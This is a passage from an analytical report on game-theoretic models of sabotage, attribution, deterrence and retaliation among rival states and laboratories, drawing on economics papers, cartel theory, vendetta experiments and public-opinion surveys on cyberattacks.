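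A reputation for hacking therefore makes a country a useful scapegoat, which also helps the country itself, because it can claim it was framed. In the early 2000s, hackers took Army helicopter specifications, Air Force flight-planning software and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter from American networks, in a series of intrusions later called Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been private Chinese citizens or another country using Chinese computers. The United States did not retaliate. Baliga and colleagues think fear of false flags was a key reason for American restraint in such cases, though it's unclear from the public record how much it mattered compared with, for example, fear of escalation.

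*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI may help investigators attribute attacks by analysing large amounts of complex evidence, but may hinder them if many attackers use similar tools or imitate one another's style. Imitation is already feasible. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told AI agents to act like five known hacking groups, and 55 to 80 percent of the techniques in the agents' successful attacks matched the assigned group's documented habits.

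### Weapons and commitments

A defender that can't improve its evidence may still be able to change how it retaliates. In 2018, the United States declared that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and in 2019 Israel bombed a building that allegedly housed Hamas hackers. Baliga and colleagues find that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options never weakens deterrence in their model. If attackers strike as often as before, the defender either responds to any given evidence as it would have done or switches to the more destructive weapon, so no attacker can expect less harm. The model leaves out some dangers, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

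A milder weapon can weaken deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the defender uses its existing weapon on the attacker, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 0.5, but the defender loses 1 if it hits an innocent party. With a milder weapon, the attacker loses 0.3 and the defender gains 0.4, and the defender loses only 0.5 if it hits an innocent party.

| Belief in the attacker's guilt | Harm to the attacker with only the existing weapon | Harm with both weapons available |
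|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% to 50% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 50% to 80% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Above 80% | 1 | 1 |

The milder weapon lets the defender act on weak evidence, but the defender is also tempted to use it in place of the harsher one when the evidence is fairly strong. If most attacks leave fairly strong evidence, attackers have less to fear than when the defender had only the harsher weapon. The defender may then do better by promising in advance never to use the milder one.

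Commitment can help more generally. A defender who weighs the evidence and chooses a response only after an attack ignores how a firm response would deter future attacks, while one who commits beforehand, for instance through a military doctrine that commanders must follow, takes this into account. Baliga and colleagues prove that no attacker attacks more often with such a commitment than without it.

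But the best doctrine can call for retaliating more after some alarms and less after others. In another of the paper's examples, a single attacker gets an opportunity half the time, and there are two kinds of alarm. The strong alarm is three times as likely after an attack as without one, while the weak alarm is equally likely either way. Without commitment, the attacker strikes at every opportunity, and the defender retaliates half the time after either alarm. With commitment, the defender retaliates after three-quarters of the strong alarms and none of the weak ones. This deters the attacker whenever its gain is small, which halves the number of attacks. The chance that a weak alarm follows a real attack then falls from 50 to 25 percent, so retaliating after one would hit an innocent party three times out of four.

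Richard Clarke and Robert Knake have proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. This would commit a defender to retaliate on the kind of weak evidence that misled the Solar Sunrise investigators. Baliga and colleagues also criticise the American strategy of 2018 for concentrating on Russia and China. A defender should direct its extra threats at the adversaries it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive. An adversary is easier to deter when its attacks are easy to trace or when a little more retaliation would change its mind.

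### Can a defender talk its way to safety?

A defender can try to deter attackers by claiming that it would retaliate hard. It can support a claim about missiles with a test or a parade, but demonstrating a cyber weapon may reveal the software flaw that the weapon exploits, which the target can then repair. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) therefore studies cheap talk, meaning claims that take no resources to make and that nobody can check.

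Their model has only one possible attacker, so the defender can miss an attack or perceive one that didn't happen, but can't mistake one attacker for another. The defender's capacity to retaliate is either strong or weak, and only the defender knows which. The defender first announces that its capacity is strong or that it is weak, and the attacker then decides whether to attack. Finally, the defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack occurred and decides whether to retaliate.

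When the attacker knows the defender's capacity and retaliation is severe enough, the attacker attacks with probability

β = π₂w / (π₁r + π₂w)

where β is now the attack rate, π₁ is the chance of an alarm after an attack and π₂ the chance of a false alarm. The defender gains r from a correct retaliation and loses w from a mistaken one. If π₁ is 0.9, π₂ is 0.1, r is 0.5 and w is 1, the attacker attacks 18 percent of the time. Halving the false alarms cuts this to 10 percent. The attacker's own gain doesn't appear in the formula, for the same reason that a heavier fine left the amount of cheating unchanged in Berentsen and colleagues' inspection game. If attacks became rarer than this, the defender would stop retaliating, and the attacks would return.

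An honest announcement can't be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker believed what the defender said, one type of defender would always gain by pretending to be the other. But partly honest announcements can survive, with a strong defender always telling the truth and a weak one sometimes claiming to be strong. The 2019 working version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, gives two numerical examples:

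| | Attack rate when the attacker ignores announcements | Attack rate with partly honest announcements | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 77.2% | 71.5% | Rises from −0.36 to −0.298 |
| Second example | 26.0% | 72.9% | Rises from −0.260 to −0.249 |

In the first example, the defender deters attacks better by admitting weakness than by claiming strength. By the paper's formulas, the attacker attacks about 87 percent of the time after a claim of strength and 41 percent after an admission of weakness. The attacker gains little by holding back after a claim of strength, because the defender will retaliate whatever it sees. After admitting weakness, the defender retaliates only if there is an alarm, so the attacker has a reason not to attack.

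In the second example, the defender gains although attacks nearly triple. More of its retaliations now hit a guilty party, and the extra attacks come mostly when the defender is strong and gains more by hitting back. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". But the defender's gain is tiny and depends on how little an attack harms a defender who retaliates correctly. In both examples, the alarm also sounds in about half of the cases with no attack. The examples show that anti-deterrence is possible, but a government with more reliable alarms has little reason to invite attacks.

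The Stimson Center (2025), a policy institute in Washington, calls cyber deterrence mainly a question of "political resolve" and recommends that states signal more clearly. The model only partly supports this, since an unverifiable announcement is useful only if the attacker has some reason to believe it.

### When should a victim name a suspect?

A victim can also accuse a suspect publicly, with or without further retaliation. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this choice as a "blame game" between one attacker and one victim. The attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. It may be invulnerable because nobody can prove its guilt, because the victim has no suitable way to hit back, or because it doesn't care about its reputation. The victim either knows which type of attacker it faces or has to guess.

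If the victim blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains g. If it blames an invulnerable one, it loses C, since it looks weak when nothing follows or suffers reprisals. Silence costs it n, for example through public anger at its inaction. A victim who believes that the attacker is vulnerable with probability v expects vg − (1 − v)C from blaming and −n from silence. It should therefore blame if v is greater than

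v* = (C − n) / (g + C)

With C at 10, g at 6 and n at 2, the victim needs to be 50 percent sure to accuse someone. If public anger raises n to 6, it needs to be only 25 percent sure. Pressure from voters or newspapers may therefore lead a victim to accuse someone on evidence it would otherwise have considered too weak.

A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker, but blames an invulnerable one only if silence would be more damaging. Edwards and colleagues see the second case in the American response to the 2016 hacking of the Democratic National Committee. The government publicly blamed Russia as pressure at home grew, although President Obama doubted that public shaming would have much effect.

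The attacker weighs its gain from the attack, G, against its loss from blame, l. If G is larger, blame can't deter it. If l is larger, a vulnerable attacker holds back when it expects the victim to blame it, or when it thinks the chance that the victim is knowledgeable is high enough. With G at 3 and l at 10, a 30 percent chance is enough. An invulnerable attacker attacks anyway, so better attribution alone can't stop it. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim seldom deters attacks by improving its own attribution, and that reducing the attacker's gain or increasing its loss from blame usually works better.

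They still see a danger in very unequal abilities. A country that can't trace attacks, and doubts that blaming an attacker would work, is likely to become a victim and may decide to attack first. Accidents and third parties are also dangers. If a third party attacks and the victim blames its main rival, the rival may respond as though it were under attack, and two countries that had both held back can end up in conflict.

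One way to deal with outsiders is to hold someone responsible for controlling them. When Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza in 2008, Israel warned that it would hold Hamas, which governed the territory, accountable for any further attacks. According to Edwards and colleagues, Hamas has usually restrained Islamic Jihad since then, as the model predicts for a vulnerable party with more to lose than to gain. The approach works only if the party held responsible can control the outsiders. Clarke and Knake's proposal extends it to every country whose servers a hacker might use, which puts the innocent at risk.

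The blame game leaves out victims who knowingly accuse an innocent party. It also treats the evidence as fixed, whereas governments can plan their actions around what observers will conclude. Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, start from the fact that people can infer guilt from circumstances without direct proof. In their model, a government takes a public action it knows is ineffective alongside a secret one that works. When the secret action succeeds, the public one provides an innocent explanation. A defender who relies on motive as well as technical evidence would have to allow for such cover stories.

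### If the attackers were competing for a prize

In all these models, attackers don't compete with each other or with the defender for a prize. Baliga and colleagues explicitly assume that one attacker's payoff doesn't depend on whether another attacks or suffers retaliation. In a contest it would, and no model described here covers that case. Changing the earlier example one piece at a time gives some idea of what would happen.

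The most obvious change is that damage to the defender helps all its rivals. If A has already ruined the defender's work, B gains less by attacking too, and may prefer to let A take the risk. A's aggression would still make attacks safer for B, but it would also make them less useful, so B might attack less.

Misidentification would benefit an attacker more in a contest than in the original model, because the attacker would not only avoid retaliation but also gain when the defender hits another rival. Suppose retaliation against A is worth 0.2 to B. When both take 20 percent of their opportunities to attack, the gain B needs from the attack itself falls from 0.088 to 0.070. When A takes 60 percent and B 20 percent, it falls from 0.024 to −0.029. B would then attack even at a small direct loss, because the defender is so likely to retaliate against A. False flags would be more tempting for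 the same reason.

The defender would also gain by weakening its rivals, whether or not they were guilty. Suppose hurting either rival adds 0.3 to the defender's payoff, and A and B again attack at 20 percent of their opportunities. The defender would then retaliate against B after 51 percent of alarms instead of 16 percent, and 20 percent of the time when there was no alarm. B would need a gain of 0.17 to attack. Deterrence would therefore strengthen at first as the benefit of hurting rivals rose, though innocent rivals would be hit more often. But if hurting a rival were worth 1, the defender would hit B whatever the evidence, so the threat of retaliation would no longer deter B from attacking.

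An attacker could also aim to create a mistaken belief. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models a hidden attack that makes the victim misjudge its own chance of success. The attacker hopes that the victim will then abandon its project. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender that fails to detect an attack only suffers the damage and misses the chance to retaliate. In a contest, the defender might also drop out because it thinks its work is hopeless, as the Michigan student could have done before she began to suspect sabotage.

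Finally, each contestant could be both attacker and victim. Baliga and colleagues suggest this as an extension and see two possible outcomes. If B attacks A, and A wrongly retaliates against C, then C may correctly trace that retaliation and hit back at A, so the conflict spreads. But if C can't tell who hit it, it may do nothing, which would stop the escalation. Their proof that there is only one equilibrium would no longer apply, because it relies on suspicion being the only link between attackers. The same rivals with the same evidence might then settle into either restraint or mutual sabotage, depending on what each expects of the others.

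## Can rivals keep to restraint when sabotage looks like bad luck?

Rivals who compete repeatedly, unlike those who meet only once, risk retaliation if they sabotage each other. If every act of sabotage were detected, that risk alone could be enough to restrain patient rivals. But when a failed experiment could be the result of either sabotage or bad luck, rivals have to decide which failures to retaliate for, and almost any rule they choose will sometimes punish an innocent rival. Price-fixing cartels have the same problem, and economists have worked out its consequences for them.

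### Price wars without cheats

Cartel members agree to produce less to keep the price high, but each can gain by secretly producing more. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model firms that cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces or when customers happen to buy less.

The firms agree on a trigger price and restrict their output as long as the market price stays above it. If the price falls below the trigger, they compete normally for a fixed time and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a period of normal competition more likely. The agreement holds if that extra risk outweighs the extra profit.

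No firm in the model ever cheats, because cheating is unprofitable, so every price war starts because of weak demand. The firms know this but still respond to low prices with price wars, because otherwise each would have a reason to cheat during periods of cooperation. A firm also doesn't gain by staying out of a price war alone, because competing is its best response while the others compete.

Green and Porter think American railways behaved this way in the 1880s. Estimates for the rail freight cartel imply about one price war a year, lasting around ten weeks. Each price war helped hold the cartel together, though an observer might have mistaken it for a collapse.

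Under a trigger rule, rivals respond to damage whatever its cause, so they don't need to detect sabotage or identify who did it. If Iran had followed such a rule when Stuxnet broke its centrifuges, it would have retaliated without first identifying the attacker. It would have done the same if faulty parts had broken them.

### A truce between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories compete for years, with invented numbers for their payoffs. In each period, both earn 10 if they hold back and 5 if they sabotage each other. If one secretly sabotages a rival that holds back, the saboteur earns 14 and the victim less than 5. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning they value a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now. Unbroken restraint is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 to each, and permanent mutual sabotage is worth 50.

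Neither laboratory can see sabotage, but both can see a serious breakdown. One occurs with probability p = 0.1 if both hold back and q = 0.5 if one of them sabotages. After a breakdown, they sabotage each other for T periods and then return to restraint. The value of this truce, V, satisfies

V = 10 + 0.9 × [V − p(1 − 0.9ᵀ)(V − 50)]

Here V − 50 is the advantage of the truce over permanent sabotage, and 1 − 0.9ᵀ is the share of that advantage lost in a punishment of T periods. Secret sabotage gains 4 at once but raises the chance of punishment from p to q, so restraint holds if

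0.9 × (q − p)(1 − 0.9ᵀ)(V − 50) ≥ 4

With three periods of punishment, the left-hand side is 3.9, which is just too low. With four it is 4.7, so restraint holds when T is at least 4. The truce is then worth about 88 instead of 100, because the laboratories also punish accidental breakdowns. In the long run they sabotage each other in 4 of every 14 periods, even though neither ever breaks the truce.

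Better concealment lowers q, which makes the necessary punishment longer and the truce less valuable:

| Breakdown rate when one side sabotages | Shortest punishment that deters sabotage | Value of the truce to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 periods | 88 |
| 40% | 5 periods | 87 |
| 30% | 13 periods | 80 |
| 27% | 42 periods | 76 |
| 20% | None is long enough | No truce, so 50 |

In the last row, sabotage still doubles the breakdown rate, but even the threat of permanent punishment is worth only 2.4, less than the gain of 4 from sabotage. Deniability therefore prevents a truce that would have benefited both sides. The table assumes that well-hidden sabotage is as profitable as the obvious kind, which may not be true.

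More patience can't always restore the truce. At a breakdown rate of 20 percent, a discount factor of at least about 0.976 makes the truce possible again, but at 17 percent no discount factor is high enough. Patient rivals care more about future punishment, but they also lose more of the truce's value to punishments that follow ordinary breakdowns.

Rivals may not know how patient the other side is. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies agreements that don't depend on exactly how patient each side is, and finds that this requirement rules out relatively more agreements as monitoring gets worse. The hardest case is private monitoring, where each side sees different evidence. In Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same price, but a laboratory may hide its failures. If it then punished its rival for them, the rival would see only the punishment, which would look like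 an unprovoked attack.

### Conflicts that begin by mistake

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that can mistake peaceful acts for hostile ones. The groups take turns acting, each time under a new leader, who sees only the other side's latest act and misreads a peaceful one as hostile with probability π. The other group is hostile by nature with probability μ₀. A normal group wants peace if the other side is peaceful, and fights only if it expects a fight.

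One misread act brings a hostile reply, which brings another, and later leaders can't tell who started it. But the longer the groups have been dealing with each other since the last fresh start, the more chances there have been for a mistake. After t periods, a leader who sees a hostile act believes that the other group is hostile by nature with probability

μₜ = μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)]

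This belief falls over time, until a leader thinks a mistake is likely enough to justify risking a peaceful act. If the other group is normal, peace returns and lasts until someone misreads an act again.

Suppose each group has a 10 percent chance of being hostile by nature (μ₀), and a peaceful act has a 5 percent chance of looking hostile (π). The payoffs are 10 for mutual peace, 7 for mutual conflict and 0 for offering peace to an aggressor. A leader who sees what looks like a hostile act one period after a fresh start believes with 69 percent probability that the other group is hostile by nature. If the leader sees it in the eighth period instead, that probability is 25 percent, and the leader tries peace. Two normal groups spend about 20 percent of the time in conflict.

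Cutting misreadings from 5 percent to 1 percent helps surprisingly little. A hostile act is then such strong evidence of hostility that leaders wait until the 32nd period to try peace, and the groups still spend about 15 percent of the time in conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that this share doesn't fall to zero as misreadings approach zero, unless the groups' initial fear of each other vanishes too.

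They see such spirals in Colombia's civil wars. After the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948, Conservatives saw rioting in Bogotá as a Liberal move against them, and the violence grew into civil war. Hard-liners were among those who led the way to the power-sharing agreement that ended it in 1957.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model applies to rivals who sabotage out of fear. The two laboratories also sabotage for gain, since each earns more by sabotaging a peaceful rival than by leaving it alone. With these payoffs, the model's only equilibrium is permanent conflict, because each leader acts once and has no later payoffs to lose. A truce between such rivals therefore needs decision-makers who expect to still be there when the punishment comes, or who care about their successors.

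### Feuds in the laboratory

People can also get into feuds when they know exactly who did what. *Vendettas* (Bolle, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) describes a game in which two players each started with a chance of winning a single prize. According to *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality* (Sugden and Wang, 2020), the players took turns either leaving things as they were or taking a fixed block of the other's chance. Part of each block was lost when it was taken, so a long feud could leave both with almost no chance of the prize. The game ended when both players stopped taking or when neither could take any more.

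Bolle and colleagues found that 60 to 80 percent of games ended in the worst possible outcome, even though self-interested players should have avoided a feud. Players who took more reported more anger. Playing the game repeatedly reduced the taking only slightly, which suggests that players weren't simply mistaken about what their opponents would do.

*Clash of the Temperaments* (Bolle and Tan, 2017) classed 53 percent of players as "Sharks", who demanded more than their equilibrium share and earned the least. The 3 percent who demanded less than their share earned the most, though such a small group is weak evidence that demanding less raises earnings. Another 17 percent punished greedy opponents. Players who were not Sharks became greedier as a game went on, so a feud could spread to people who had not wanted one.

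Feuds were much milder in *Pointless vendettas* (2009), where two groups of four could pay to reduce each other's earnings over ten rounds. The destruction rate was only 13 percent, apparently because players feared retaliation. Destroying the other group's money brought no material gain, whereas taking in the vendetta game raised a player's own chance of the prize, at least until the opponent replied. Sabotage in a contest offers a similar gain, which makes the higher rate in the vendetta game more worrying.

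### What would make a truce easier to keep

Fewer ordinary breakdowns would make sabotage easier to detect, which can make a truce possible. Suppose the ordinary breakdown rate falls from 10 to 5 percent while the rate under sabotage stays at 20 percent. The previously impossible truce now works with punishments of 16 periods, and is worth about 87. But if sabotage always adds 10 percentage points, the rate under sabotage falls to 15 percent, and no punishment is long enough to sustain the truce. Greater reliability alone may therefore not make a truce possible in a field where failures are common, as they are in AI training.

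Rivals can also share information. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study cartels whose members see one another's sales but not one another's prices. Some price-fixing firms have hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports. A laboratory that opened its failure records in the same way might give away its methods or show a saboteur which attacks had worked.

An inquiry after each breakdown would spare some innocent rivals from punishment. Suppose it clears 80 percent of ordinary breakdowns but also 20 percent of those caused by sabotage. If sabotage raises the breakdown rate from 10 to 50 percent, as before, four periods of punishment are still enough to deter it, and the value of the truce rises from 88 to 97. Each laboratory would still benefit if it gave up about 9 per inquiry, almost a whole period's payoff. But if sabotage raises the breakdown rate only to 20 percent,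 the truce fails even with the same inquiry.

Inquiries also take time, and delay weakens the threat of punishment. The threat of four periods of sabotage in response to a breakdown is worth 4.7 if the punishment starts at once, about 4.3 if it starts one period later and 3.8 if it starts two periods later. Since sabotage gains 4, a two-period delay makes the threat too weak to deter it, and the punishment has to last longer.

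Slower information can help very patient rivals cooperate. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, find that reporting accumulated evidence sooner reduces the possibilities for cooperation when the interest rate is low. In the laboratory example, suppose sabotage raises the breakdown rate to 17 percent and the discount factor is 0.997, a level of patience few real rivals have. The laboratories can't sustain a truce by judging every period separately. They can sustain one if an inspector reports only every second period and they punish, permanently, only if there was a breakdown in both periods. Neither laboratory then knows whether the first period had a breakdown when it chooses whether to sabotage in the second, so the same threat of punishment deters sabotage in both.

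Limited punishment makes accidents less damaging. In the original example, permanent punishment would reduce the value of the truce from 88 to 76, while punishment lasting fewer than four periods would fail to deter. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2015) describes a more forgiving rule for rivals whose private circumstances change. The players count acts of aggression and punish only when the number becomes suspiciously high. Under any such rule, a rival can try to stay just below the limit.

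A less ambitious truce may also last longer. Green and Porter note that a cartel may do best by giving up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. Suppose the laboratories tolerate petty interference, which lowers each one's normal payoff to 9 but cuts the gain from serious sabotage to 1.5. Now 11 periods of punishment are enough to deter serious sabotage, even when it raises the breakdown rate only to 20 percent. The truce is worth about 75, compared with 50 for permanent sabotage.

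None of these calculations includes anger. In the vendetta experiments, cooling-off periods reduced aggression, and so did giving players another way to vent their feelings. A pause for an inquiry could have the same effect, even if the inquiry finds nothing.

### A race with a last round

The main objection is that a race ends. Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time, with no final period. If both laboratories know that period 20 is the last, no future punishment can deter sabotage in it. Both will therefore sabotage in period 20 whatever happens in period 19, which leaves nothing to deter sabotage in period 19 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

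An uncertain finish does less damage to a truce than a known one. If the race may end after any period, the laboratories discount the future more heavily. With the original breakdown rates, a truce is possible only if the chance of ending is at most about 20 percent per period, so the race must be likely to last several more periods.

A decisive finish also increases what a rival can gain from sabotage. In the original example, the threat of permanent punishment is worth at most about 9.5, so rivals will break the truce in any period when sabotage gains them more than that. Near the end of a close race, one well-timed act could decide who gets the whole prize, so the temptation is greatest just as the threat of punishment is disappearing.

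Real people don't reason backward so strictly, and their behaviour can depart from the theory in either direction. The Bonn students sabotaged much less than selfish players would have, but the players in the vendetta game fought when theory predicted peace.

Rivals also usually keep dealing with each other after a race ends. Firms meet again in other markets, and states still trade, negotiate and compete over other things. A loser can use those later dealings to punish a winner it suspects of sabotage. This threat deters sabotage only if the loser could do enough damage to outweigh the prize, so it fails if winning leaves the loser unable to punish the winner.

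## Why do some victims hold back even when they know the culprit?

A victim who has identified the saboteur and could hit back may still decide not to. For two years of the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. Benjamin Arbitter's *Book Review* (2020) in the Small Wars Journal says declassified intelligence documents later revealed that American officials had known about this and had worked to keep it secret, even though their own forces were being attacked.

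Baliga and colleagues' model does not explain this restraint, because its defender holds back only when unsure who attacked. American officials had little doubt about the Soviet pilots, but they had reason to fear what the public might demand if it found out.

### Secrets that enemies keep together

Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) argues that powerful states hide their part in foreign wars to keep those wars limited. Keeping an intervention "backstage" protects leaders from pressure at home to escalate. Shulsky's review of the book, also titled *Secret Wars* (2019), adds that a government can get the same protection by not publicising what its enemy is doing, because hawks on both sides then have nothing to be angry about.

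Carson calls this collusion. According to Lawfare's review of his book, he mostly means tacit cooperation, in which each side sees that the other is keeping quiet and does the same. War on the Rocks (2019) reports that, in Carson's view, most attempts to hide activities from the enemy fail, and the secrecy mainly keeps the public from knowing. When the Reagan administration moved from harassing Soviet forces in Afghanistan to trying to drive them out, it still hid some of its activities to prevent a wider war.

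States that intervene secretly often give up effectiveness, because open intervention would work better. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a scholarly discussion of Carson's book, treats this as one of the puzzles he set out to solve. Leaders accept a less effective operation in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

An example with numbers invented for this report shows how this changes a victim's choice. The attacker gains 3 from an attack, and the victim loses 3. If the victim retaliates, the attacker loses 8. The victim gains 4 because retaliation discourages future attacks, but also expects to lose 6 from a wider conflict. If the public knows about the attack and the victim's leaders do nothing, they lose another 5 in support.

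| Victim's response | Victim's payoff if the public doesn't know | Victim's payoff if the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −3 | −8 |
| Retaliates | −5 | −5 |

The victim retaliates if the public knows about the attack and otherwise does nothing. After an attack, both sides therefore prefer to keep it secret. The attacker then gets a payoff of 3 instead of −5, and the victim gets −3 instead of −5.

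A victim may prefer to stay quiet after an attack, but before one, it is better off if the attacker expects it to publish everything it finds. An attacker who expected that would not attack, and the victim would lose nothing. Collusion can keep one incident from growing into a war, but it also makes the next incident safer for whoever starts it.

In the example, silence would not protect the attacker if retaliation were worth more than 6 to the victim, because the victim would then hit back whether or not anyone else knew. Carson's theory is about limited wars, in which the outside powers are holding back much of their strength and want to keep doing so. A government that would welcome a bigger fight has no reason to keep its enemy's secret.

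### Denials that nobody believes

Sometimes the public also knows who did it. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that new technology, changes in the media and the growing use of special forces and private military companies have made plausible deniability even less credible. States still use covert action, but leaders have embraced "implausible deniability", in which a state refuses to admit something that most observers believe it did. Cormac and Aldrich therefore define covert action as "unacknowledged interference in the affairs of others", which doesn't require anyone to be fooled.

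*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes deniability from uncertainty. There was hardly any doubt about where the "little green men" in Ukraine, soldiers without insignia, had come from. Iran denied involvement in the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence, while the Houthis, an Iranian-aligned group in Yemen, claimed responsibility.

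A denial can help the attacker even if the victim does not believe it. The victim may be unable to publish its proof without exposing an informant or an unrepaired software flaw, so other countries may see its retaliation as unprovoked. If the attacker used a proxy, meaning an armed group or hacking crew that acts on a state's behalf, outsiders cannot be sure how much the state controlled it. A denial also gives the victim's leaders an excuse to hold back, because they can say the matter is still under investigation. That is much harder to say if the attacker has publicly claimed responsibility.

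Physical attacks can go unacknowledged too. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building that Israel believed was a nuclear reactor, at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert. Many people soon suspected Israel, but its government said nothing officially for more than a decade. Syria did not retaliate. It couldn't complain loudly about losing a secret reactor without admitting that it had one, and Israel's silence spared President Assad a public humiliation that might have forced him to respond.

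Syria is the clearest example of a victim that held back although it knew the culprit, but it is hard to say how much Israel's silence contributed. Syria was much weaker than Israel and might have stayed quiet even if Israel had announced the strike the next morning. The target also mattered. If Israel had bombed a power station in Damascus, Syria would have had nothing to hide, and the public could have seen the smoke.

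### Do people want less revenge for a cyberattack?

Researchers can measure any public pressure to retaliate by describing an attack to people and asking how their government should respond. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider did this with almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market. They report in Good Authority that participants read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure, with more or less severe consequences. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliatory airstrikes was 42 percent after a cyberattack, 55 percent after an airstrike and 62 percent after a nuclear attack.

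Kreps and Schneider suggest that the gap of 13 percentage points between cyber and conventional attacks could exist because people find it hard to imagine a cyberattack on that scale, because the deaths would come days later, or because the attacker would be harder to identify. Only the last explanation has much to do with secrecy.

A poll about a real event found a larger gap. In December 2020, the security company FireEye revealed that hackers had broken into government departments and large companies through SolarWinds software, and American officials soon blamed Russia. Pollsters asked 2,500 Americans how they would most like the government to respond. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 42 percent chose a cyber or physical attack on Russia, and another 42 percent chose sanctions. When asked about a hypothetical Russian-sponsored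 physical attack that stole large amounts of personal data, more than two thirds preferred to attack. This comparison is less controlled, because only the hack had actually happened, and fewer than half of the respondents had seen much news about it.

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) tried to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of using computers. Their survey experiment independently varied the means of attack, the damage, how certain the government was about the attacker and how long it took to find out. They used the last two to measure covertness, which affected support for retaliation more than the means or the damage did. Physical attacks that were as covert as cyberattacks also drew less support for retaliation. Secrecy may therefore explain part of the restraint people show after cyberattacks, and an attacker who secretly used explosives could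 benefit from the same restraint.

They also found high support for retaliation regardless of the scale of the damage, which is harder to reconcile with other work. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel news reports of cyber and conventional terror attacks. Only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans generally want to answer a cyberattack in kind, but become willing to escalate as the deaths and economic damage increase. The amount of damage may affect how harshly people want to retaliate more than whether they want to retaliate at all.

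Doubt about who carried out an attack also protects a country less if it has a bad reputation. In a later experiment, 2,025 Americans compared pairs of scenarios. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), a typical pair might set an attack that intelligence sources were 70 percent sure came from China against one they were 40 percent sure came from the United Kingdom. Lower certainty went with less support for retaliation, but *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, the article on the experiment, reports that allies benefited from the doubt more than rivals did.

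### Future officers and a deniable attack

All these surveys sampled ordinary citizens, and most of them dealt with uncertainty about the culprit. In a 2026 experiment, Sukin and Hedgecock instead surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and told some of them plainly that Iran was involved. Every cadet read that an attack in Somalia had killed four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. Depending on the version, the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and it used either armed force or a cyberattack. Each cadet then chose one response from a list that ranged from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state.

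Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but less intense. They count 40.7 percent of cadets as escalating after a cyberattack and 5 percent after an armed attack. Part of this difference comes from how they define escalation. Answering a cyberattack with a physical attack on insurgents counts as escalation, but none of the listed responses to an armed attack by the Iranian army could count, because a physical attack on Iran would only be proportional. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and show that the cadets weren't choosing at random. For example, 54 percent escalated after a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, compared with the 43 percent expected from random choices.

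Their estimates for particular responses are easier to interpret. These estimates adjust for the cadets' backgrounds and political views, and compare each type of attack with an armed attack or an attack by the Iranian army.

| Feature of the attack | Change in support for any military response, in percentage points | Change in support for a physical attack on a state, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
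| Cyber means instead of armed force | +6, not statistically significant | −8 |
| Iranian-sponsored insurgents instead of the Iranian army | +5, not statistically significant | −21 |
| Insurgents with no named sponsor instead of the Iranian army | +10 | −24 |

Cadets were at least as willing to use force after a deniable attack as after an open one, but they directed it at the insurgents who carried out the attack rather than at Iran, the sponsor. When the Iranian army attacked, 27 percent wanted a physical attack on Iran. When insurgents with known ties to Iran attacked, only 7 percent did, although 71 percent of the cadets in that group thought the ties were strong. In the formula for the expected penalty, deniability reduced the sponsor's loss but did not lower the chance of a response.

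Acting through a proxy also protected Iran more than using a cyberattack did. Support for physical retaliation against a state was 8 points lower when the original attack was a cyberattack, and 21 points lower when the attacker was an Iranian-sponsored proxy. A third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack still wanted to respond with physical force.

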